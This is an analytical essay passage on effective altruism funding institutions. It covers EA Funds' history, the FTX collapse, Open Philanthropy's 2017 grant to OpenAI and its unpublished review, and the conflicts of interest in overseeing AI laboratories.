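Within about a year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had conceded much of Hoffman's case about the funds. In *EA Funds* (2018), CEA said it no longer believed that they would significantly improve the average EA donation. It had assumed that managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would easily find good grants that their employers were reluctant to make, but this had not always been true. It also worried that relying on two employers reduced the diversity of views behind funding decisions. It now said that donors who knew the community well might do better by deciding for themselves where to give.

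Beckstead stepped down that summer. He had expected to find more grants that Open Philanthropy couldn't make, and he thought his time was better spent on his main job. This supports the objection that donors had been sending money to people who already had plenty.

CEA also apologised for its poor communication. Donors had been asking for visible balances and more regular grants, while CEA had moved staff to other projects. The balances it eventually published were lower than those it had reported in March. The Animal Welfare Fund's March figure had included more than $500,000 in payments that had not arrived, and some large December "donations" had been entered by people trying out the website.

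Committees replaced the single managers, and EA Funds separated from CEA in 2020. But the links with Open Philanthropy returned. In *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, Vollmer and Deere (2021) announced teams chosen through a private process. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, and Max Daniel, who became chair of the infrastructure fund, did so in November 2022.

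### FTX

Beckstead had by then left Open Philanthropy to run the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance to earn money for effective charities, and MacAskill advised the foundation's Future Fund. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. Beckstead, MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund's team resigned. They said publicly that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants and that they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that financed it. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

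Effective Ventures, the legal parent of CEA and EA Funds, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Effective Ventures said Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct as early as 2018, though not about this fraud.

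Hoffman's model fits how people came to trust Bankman-Fried. Those who trusted Beckstead and MacAskill had a reason to trust Bankman-Fried's fund, where both men worked, and the fund's money made the movement look more successful. Some people assumed that the movement's leaders had vetted FTX, and later learned that nobody had been responsible for doing so.

Bankman-Fried took money that customers had deposited with his exchange, a fraud that did not rely on an inflated record of charitable results. Even if the Future Fund had measured the effects of every grant, it would have missed the shortfall in FTX's accounts. FTX had also eased the concentration that worried Hoffman in 2017 by giving the movement a second very large funder. When it failed, the movement's own organisations depended even more on Open Philanthropy.

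EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both tried to reduce that dependence. Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, reported in *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) that Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the past year. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal and Daniel at Open Philanthropy, also sat on Effective Ventures' board and advised Parikh. He said that some fund managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. The two chairs agreed to step down, and Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that others gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million each. Zabel warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement. Hoffman had feared that donors would draw that inference from a large donor's money.

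EA Funds' separation from CEA did not last. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) argued that EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA, but admitted that its grantmakers might favour CEA's interests and that they could not entirely eliminate this bias. Open Philanthropy no longer funded EA Funds' grants, but it gave $602,000 towards operating expenses in 2025. EA Funds is also taking over the management of a separate CEA programme, funded by Coefficient Giving, that makes grants to local EA groups.

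### Narrow projects and outside managers

Hoffman compared the movement to a bank that has lent too much to one borrower. A bank can call in a small loan, but it keeps lending to a very large borrower because it can't afford to let that borrower fail. His remedy was to keep each organisation's scope narrow, ask for trust separately each time, and give more responsibility to outsiders.

A narrow focus helps donors know what they are supporting, but it doesn't make results easier to check. The Long-Term Future Fund gradually narrowed its focus to mostly AI risk, where nobody can observe the disasters that a grant prevents. GiveWell grew much larger, and its size helped it pay for the surveys and mortality research that exposed its mistakes.

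Hoffman's example of a good outsider was Chris Blattman, a development economist who runs randomised trials. A reader found that Blattman gave his own money to Amnesty International, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Democratic National Committee, which most people in EA would consider ineffective. Such differences are partly why one would ask an outsider, but donors would have had to take his judgement on trust too. Loïc Watine has directed EA Funds since January 2026. He came from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation with which Blattman has worked.

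In spring 2026 EA Funds admitted that some applicants had waited too long for decisions and that it had communicated too little. It blamed a lack of full-time leaders. The Animal Welfare Fund had hired a full-time leader, and the amount it raised each year had grown from about $3 million to $10 million. Hoffman objected to using money moved as a measure, but EA Funds also reported better conditions for billions of animals. GiveWell still recommends the global health fund's grants, as it did in 2017.

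Later in 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund closed, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund under a new full-time team, promised quarterly reports, and asked donors to judge the new fund by those reports rather than its launch post. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing managers explained that they had not passed on the name because the fund's record reflected particular people's judgement, and a new team using the name would start with a reputation it had not earned. This reasoning is close to Hoffman's own argument. The managers did pass on about a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $1 million from donors who had trusted the old team.

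Giving What We Can, now a separate charity, has also changed its practice. It now assesses grantmakers before recommending them, instead of calling EA Funds the best option. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it declined to apply its favourable assessment of the old fund to the new one, which must first build a record of grants. It had approached eight grantmakers and evaluators working on global catastrophic risks that year, but only one was available and ready for assessment.

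## The OpenAI grant and who checks AI safety institutions

Donors to EA Funds could at least read a list of the grants its managers had made. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was harder for outsiders to judge, because it mainly paid for a say in private meetings. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

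OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on future policy problems.

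Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It explained that its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, arrived within 20 years. It thought that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. That was a good forecast about OpenAI, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

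Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable laboratories largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for the grant's recipient. It had also consulted other laboratories and safety groups but did not name them or publish their views.

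The follow-up plan was good by Hoffman's standards because it set out in advance what Open Philanthropy would look for. Each year, Open Philanthropy would informally review whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or its own thinking about AI risk, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading laboratories, and how far the two organizations' leaders agreed about AI risk. At the end of the grant's term, it would review more fully whether OpenAI was reducing the risks of AI, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it do so.

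### Choosing, designing and steering

Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy's claims about its own judgement had been growing faster than the evidence for them. A passive funder chooses among plans that charities have already made, and needs only to choose better than other donors. An active funder helps to design a programme and finds partners to carry it out, which takes the judgement of a good charity founder. A funder that buys control of an organisation claims to know better than the people running it, even before deciding what they should do differently.

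Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that he preferred to fund charities as passively as possible, because a good charity usually knows its field better than its funder does. By 2017, however, Open Philanthropy trusted his view of OpenAI because it expected its active grants to turn out well. It expected this because it had chosen them by a process similar to GiveWell's, but nobody had compared GiveWell's predictions with results. Hoffman therefore saw the grant as part of a moral confidence game.

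Hoffman also thought the grant was inconsistent with Open Philanthropy's usual practice. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing most of a group's money, partly because its feedback might then distort the group's work. Hoffman admired this caution, but wondered why Karnofsky's judgement was good enough to steer OpenAI and no other group. If OpenAI needed wiser directors, he asked, why not buy a seat for Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or the computer scientist Stuart Russell? Open Philanthropy had pointed out that OpenAI had plenty of other funding, so the grant would not make it dependent. That addresses the risk of dominating a grantee, but doesn't show that Karnofsky was the right person for the board seat.

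Hoffman did not think Karnofsky was a bad choice. Karnofsky had engaged with the arguments about AI risk for longer and more directly than OpenAI's founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Hoffman expected a small and ill-defined improvement in exchange for a lot of Karnofsky's attention and more legitimacy for OpenAI. The family connection worried Hoffman because he saw no compelling case for the grant, but it was not his main objection.

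### The price of endorsement

Hoffman (2017) raised the worry about legitimacy in a companion post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the $30 million meant little to OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public backing for it as a safety project. Some people had called the board seat a bargain because the grant was only 3% of that pledge, but Hoffman thought the low price was the problem. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

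Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the person most closely linking Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, replied that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and might simply have valued Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman was thinking of people who would arrive a year later, see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI, notice that its other safety grantees were not objecting, and conclude that everyone agreed.

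Another reader pointed out that pledges are not cash, so $30 million might matter to OpenAI. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be enlarging a laboratory whose mission he thought increased the danger. The reader was probably right about the money. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. At $10 million a year, the grant could have covered nearly a third of that. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary reason to want the money, and Hoffman could not infer from the size of the grant that OpenAI really wanted an endorsement.

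His worry about the endorsement's effects has held up better. In 2023 a commenter on the EA Forum called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, but thought its main possible harm was implicitly encouraging people in EA to work at OpenAI. The commenter guessed that these people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than the money had, although most of them would have worked there without the grant. This is one person's guess, but it carries some weight because the commenter was defending the grant.

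### Replies in 2017

A LessWrong reader asked Hoffman why a funder that moved to projects with a higher expected value (the possible benefits weighted by their probabilities) shouldn't think it had become more effective. Hoffman agreed that the funder should raise its estimate of its own impact somewhat. But a funder that had merely become more credulous would raise its estimates too, so the estimates can't serve as a track record. This argument doesn't rule out bold grants. A funder that waits for proof will never back a project with a small chance of an enormous benefit, and Open Philanthropy had said openly that it was willing to take such chances.

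The same reader thought Hoffman had made Good Ventures sound like a distant donor with blind faith in its advisers, even though the two organisations ran Open Philanthropy together and shared an office. Hoffman replied that, when he last checked, Good Ventures' only dedicated employee was its president, Cari Tuna. He said that even in a shared office, she depended heavily on the staff to assess the grants they themselves had recommended.

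Open Philanthropy had said that influence was the main purpose of its grant to OpenAI. Others saw the board seat as a sensible safeguard because it gave Karnofsky some oversight of the money, and large investors in young companies often get seats for this reason. But that argument fits a grant made mainly for some other purpose, where the seat only protects the gift.

### From Karnofsky to the board crisis

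Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Helen Toner, whom he had managed at Open Philanthropy, succeeded him, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. OpenAI mentioned her work at Open Philanthropy when it announced her appointment, but by then she was at Georgetown University. Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy had any right to choose his successor.

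In November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. She later said the dispute had been about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023).

In May 2026 Toner testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that management had routinely left directors uninformed. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports her most striking example. Toner had tried to remove the people she was describing, so hers is one side's account. If she is right, directors could dismiss the chief executive but did not know enough about the company to supervise it. Karnofsky may have learned more on his weekly visits, but there is no public account of what he learned.

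### The missing review

Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the review it planned for the end of the grant. Magnuson (2022) asked about it on the EA Forum, in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, and nobody could point to one. A reader replied that OpenAI had started taking investors' money in 2019, when it became a limited-profit company, so it was no longer a cost-effective place for donations. That could explain why Open Philanthropy made no further grant, but not why it apparently never published a review of the first one.

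Outsiders can answer some of Open Philanthropy's questions. OpenAI is still a leading laboratory, and the founding of Anthropic and the attempt to remove Altman suggest serious disagreements with its leadership. But the case for the grant depended on the partnership changing OpenAI's actions, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

Insiders have offered only general assurances. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about grants that might do harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He said being part of its early decisions had been important and brought benefits. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript, but he plainly did not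 count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

Someone, apparently Moskovitz, gave a fuller defence of the grant on the EA Forum after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI had needed the grant to get started. Without it, he thought, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, so the grant might even have slowed OpenAI down. He said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what difference one director makes.

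A critic answered that research is partly luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. A laboratory with $100 million would then have a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and an extra $30 million would raise it to 73%. A laboratory with the full $1 billion would almost certainly succeed without the extra money. The grant's effect on the pace of AI therefore depends on how much of the pledged money OpenAI could have drawn on, which neither of them settled.

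Another commenter recalled hearing from Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, that the grant had led to good changes she could not describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. Board members are normally bound by confidentiality, but this meant that Open Philanthropy might never be free to demonstrate the benefit of its $30 million grant.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far for alignment research over four years. An EA Forum reader wrote that the grant seemed to have succeeded, treating a promise as an achievement, which Hoffman had warned against. A second reader pointed out that this would be a tiny share of the computing power OpenAI would have by 2027. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power.

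### Foreseeable mistake or bad luck?

In 2024 a LessWrong user argued that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any further say in AI safety decisions. The user reasoned that companies rarely turn down enormous profits, so Open Philanthropy should have expected OpenAI to put progress ahead of safety. The user also thought the grant had helped OpenAI look responsible and had drawn people to work there.

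Defenders replied that the critic had to show the grant was obviously bad in 2017, not just point to how OpenAI had turned out. They argued that Open Philanthropy had been buying influence, which can be worth trying for even if the attempt will probably fail. When the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave him a real chance of staying out, and if he had, many of the same critics might have praised the grant. One participant thought the real mistake was losing the board seat. Another thought the venture had probably done more harm than good but had still been a great bet at the time.

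Another dispute concerned incentives. If a movement punishes leaders for visible failures, they will avoid bold grants, because hardly anyone notices the good grants they pass up. One commenter suggested judging leaders by how they had treated critics at the time, which seems fairer than judging them by results alone. By that standard, Open Philanthropy does reasonably well for stating its reasons and personal ties, but badly for never publishing the review.

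Someone else remarked that the best evidence of a foreseeable mistake would be people who had said so at the time. Hoffman had come close. In 2017 he warned about lending OpenAI legitimacy, and suspected that joining "the bad guys" to restrain them must often be a mistake. But he stopped short of calling the grant bad. His essay shows that a careful outsider could see the main risks, which is much less than showing that the decision was indefensible. (The Hoffman post that came up in the 2024 thread was a different one, about moral language and accuracy.)

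### Who checks the funders?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) widened the argument from one grant to Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He does not cite Hoffman but shares his concern about judgement that outsiders cannot correct. Yudkowsky believed that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Open Philanthropy had based its funding on two mistaken views: that human-level AI was probably at least 30 years away, and that the chance of it destroying humanity was below 10%. His examples were a 2020 forecast by Cotra and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. He invited people to prove him wrong, but only with evidence that those who disagreed with these views had controlled substantial funding or publicity. Yudkowsky was not neutral, since MIRI, which he founded, had wanted Open Philanthropy's money.

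Yudkowsky had also blamed "Oxford EA", and Toby Ord had records he could answer with. In 2017, Ord and seven others at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, had each written down when they expected human-level AI. Their individual median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median across the group was 2034. The records are good evidence of what those researchers believed, but the researchers did not control Open Philanthropy's grants.

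The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the two reports as honest attempts to put reasoning in public where others could challenge it, though he agreed that the authors' jobs at a big funder complicated matters. Yudkowsky replied that honest people had still ended up with beliefs that suited their funders and friends. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, defended the forecast itself. Cotra had been predicting when AI would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, and Barnett still thought 2050 was a reasonable median.

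The OpenAI grant is evidence against Yudkowsky's account. Open Philanthropy justified the grant, then by far its largest for AI, partly by the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. On LessWrong, a commenter familiar with the staff's views said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had also gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks, though outsiders can't easily confirm this.

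Open Philanthropy had sought outside criticism through a contest for essays challenging its views on AI, but Yudkowsky complained that the prizes went only to people who argued for later dates and lower risks. An institution that picks the winners among its own critics can easily favour the critics it finds comfortable. But independent judges could have made things worse. One panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had a better general record than Cotra but underestimated AI far more than she did. In 2022 the panel predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's report had expected runs costing $1 billion by 2025.

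### From one shared house to two laboratories

Critics of the personal ties in AI safety now worry more about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the people Open Philanthropy named in its 2017 disclosures have since moved into senior positions on both sides.

| Person | In March 2017 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy, joining OpenAI's board | Employee of Anthropic |
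| Daniela Amodei | Engaged to Karnofsky | Married to Karnofsky; co-founder and president of Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy | Member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and adviser to the US government's AI testing body |

One participant in the 2024 debate, who had opposed working inside the laboratories for years, said it was hard to find anyone to argue the other side in public. Many of the people who disagreed had confidentiality obligations or did not want to imply anything bad about Anthropic. When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, he addressed his own conflict of interest, saying that his new role would give him no authority over grants and that people would have to decide for themselves how to weigh the conflict. He added that he would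 pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he supported would mostly reduce the value of the shares he was exposed to. This is a fair answer to the suspicion of greed, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether living and working among Anthropic's leaders has made him too confident in them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators with a legal right to information would not have to learn about a major product from social media. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). His suspicion is reasonable insofar as the companies help choose the tests or the testers. Even an excellent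 testing regime would examine only AI systems and the companies that build them, so it would not show whether a philanthropist's grant had made either safer.

Independent testers are also hard to find, because few people have the expertise and many of those who do have worked for the companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has put Christiano on its safety and security committee. His job there resembles the one Karnofsky took on in 2017, although Karnofsky's came with a $30 million grant. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on testing advanced models for the US government. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will not take part in the center's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations, including those of OpenAI's competitors.
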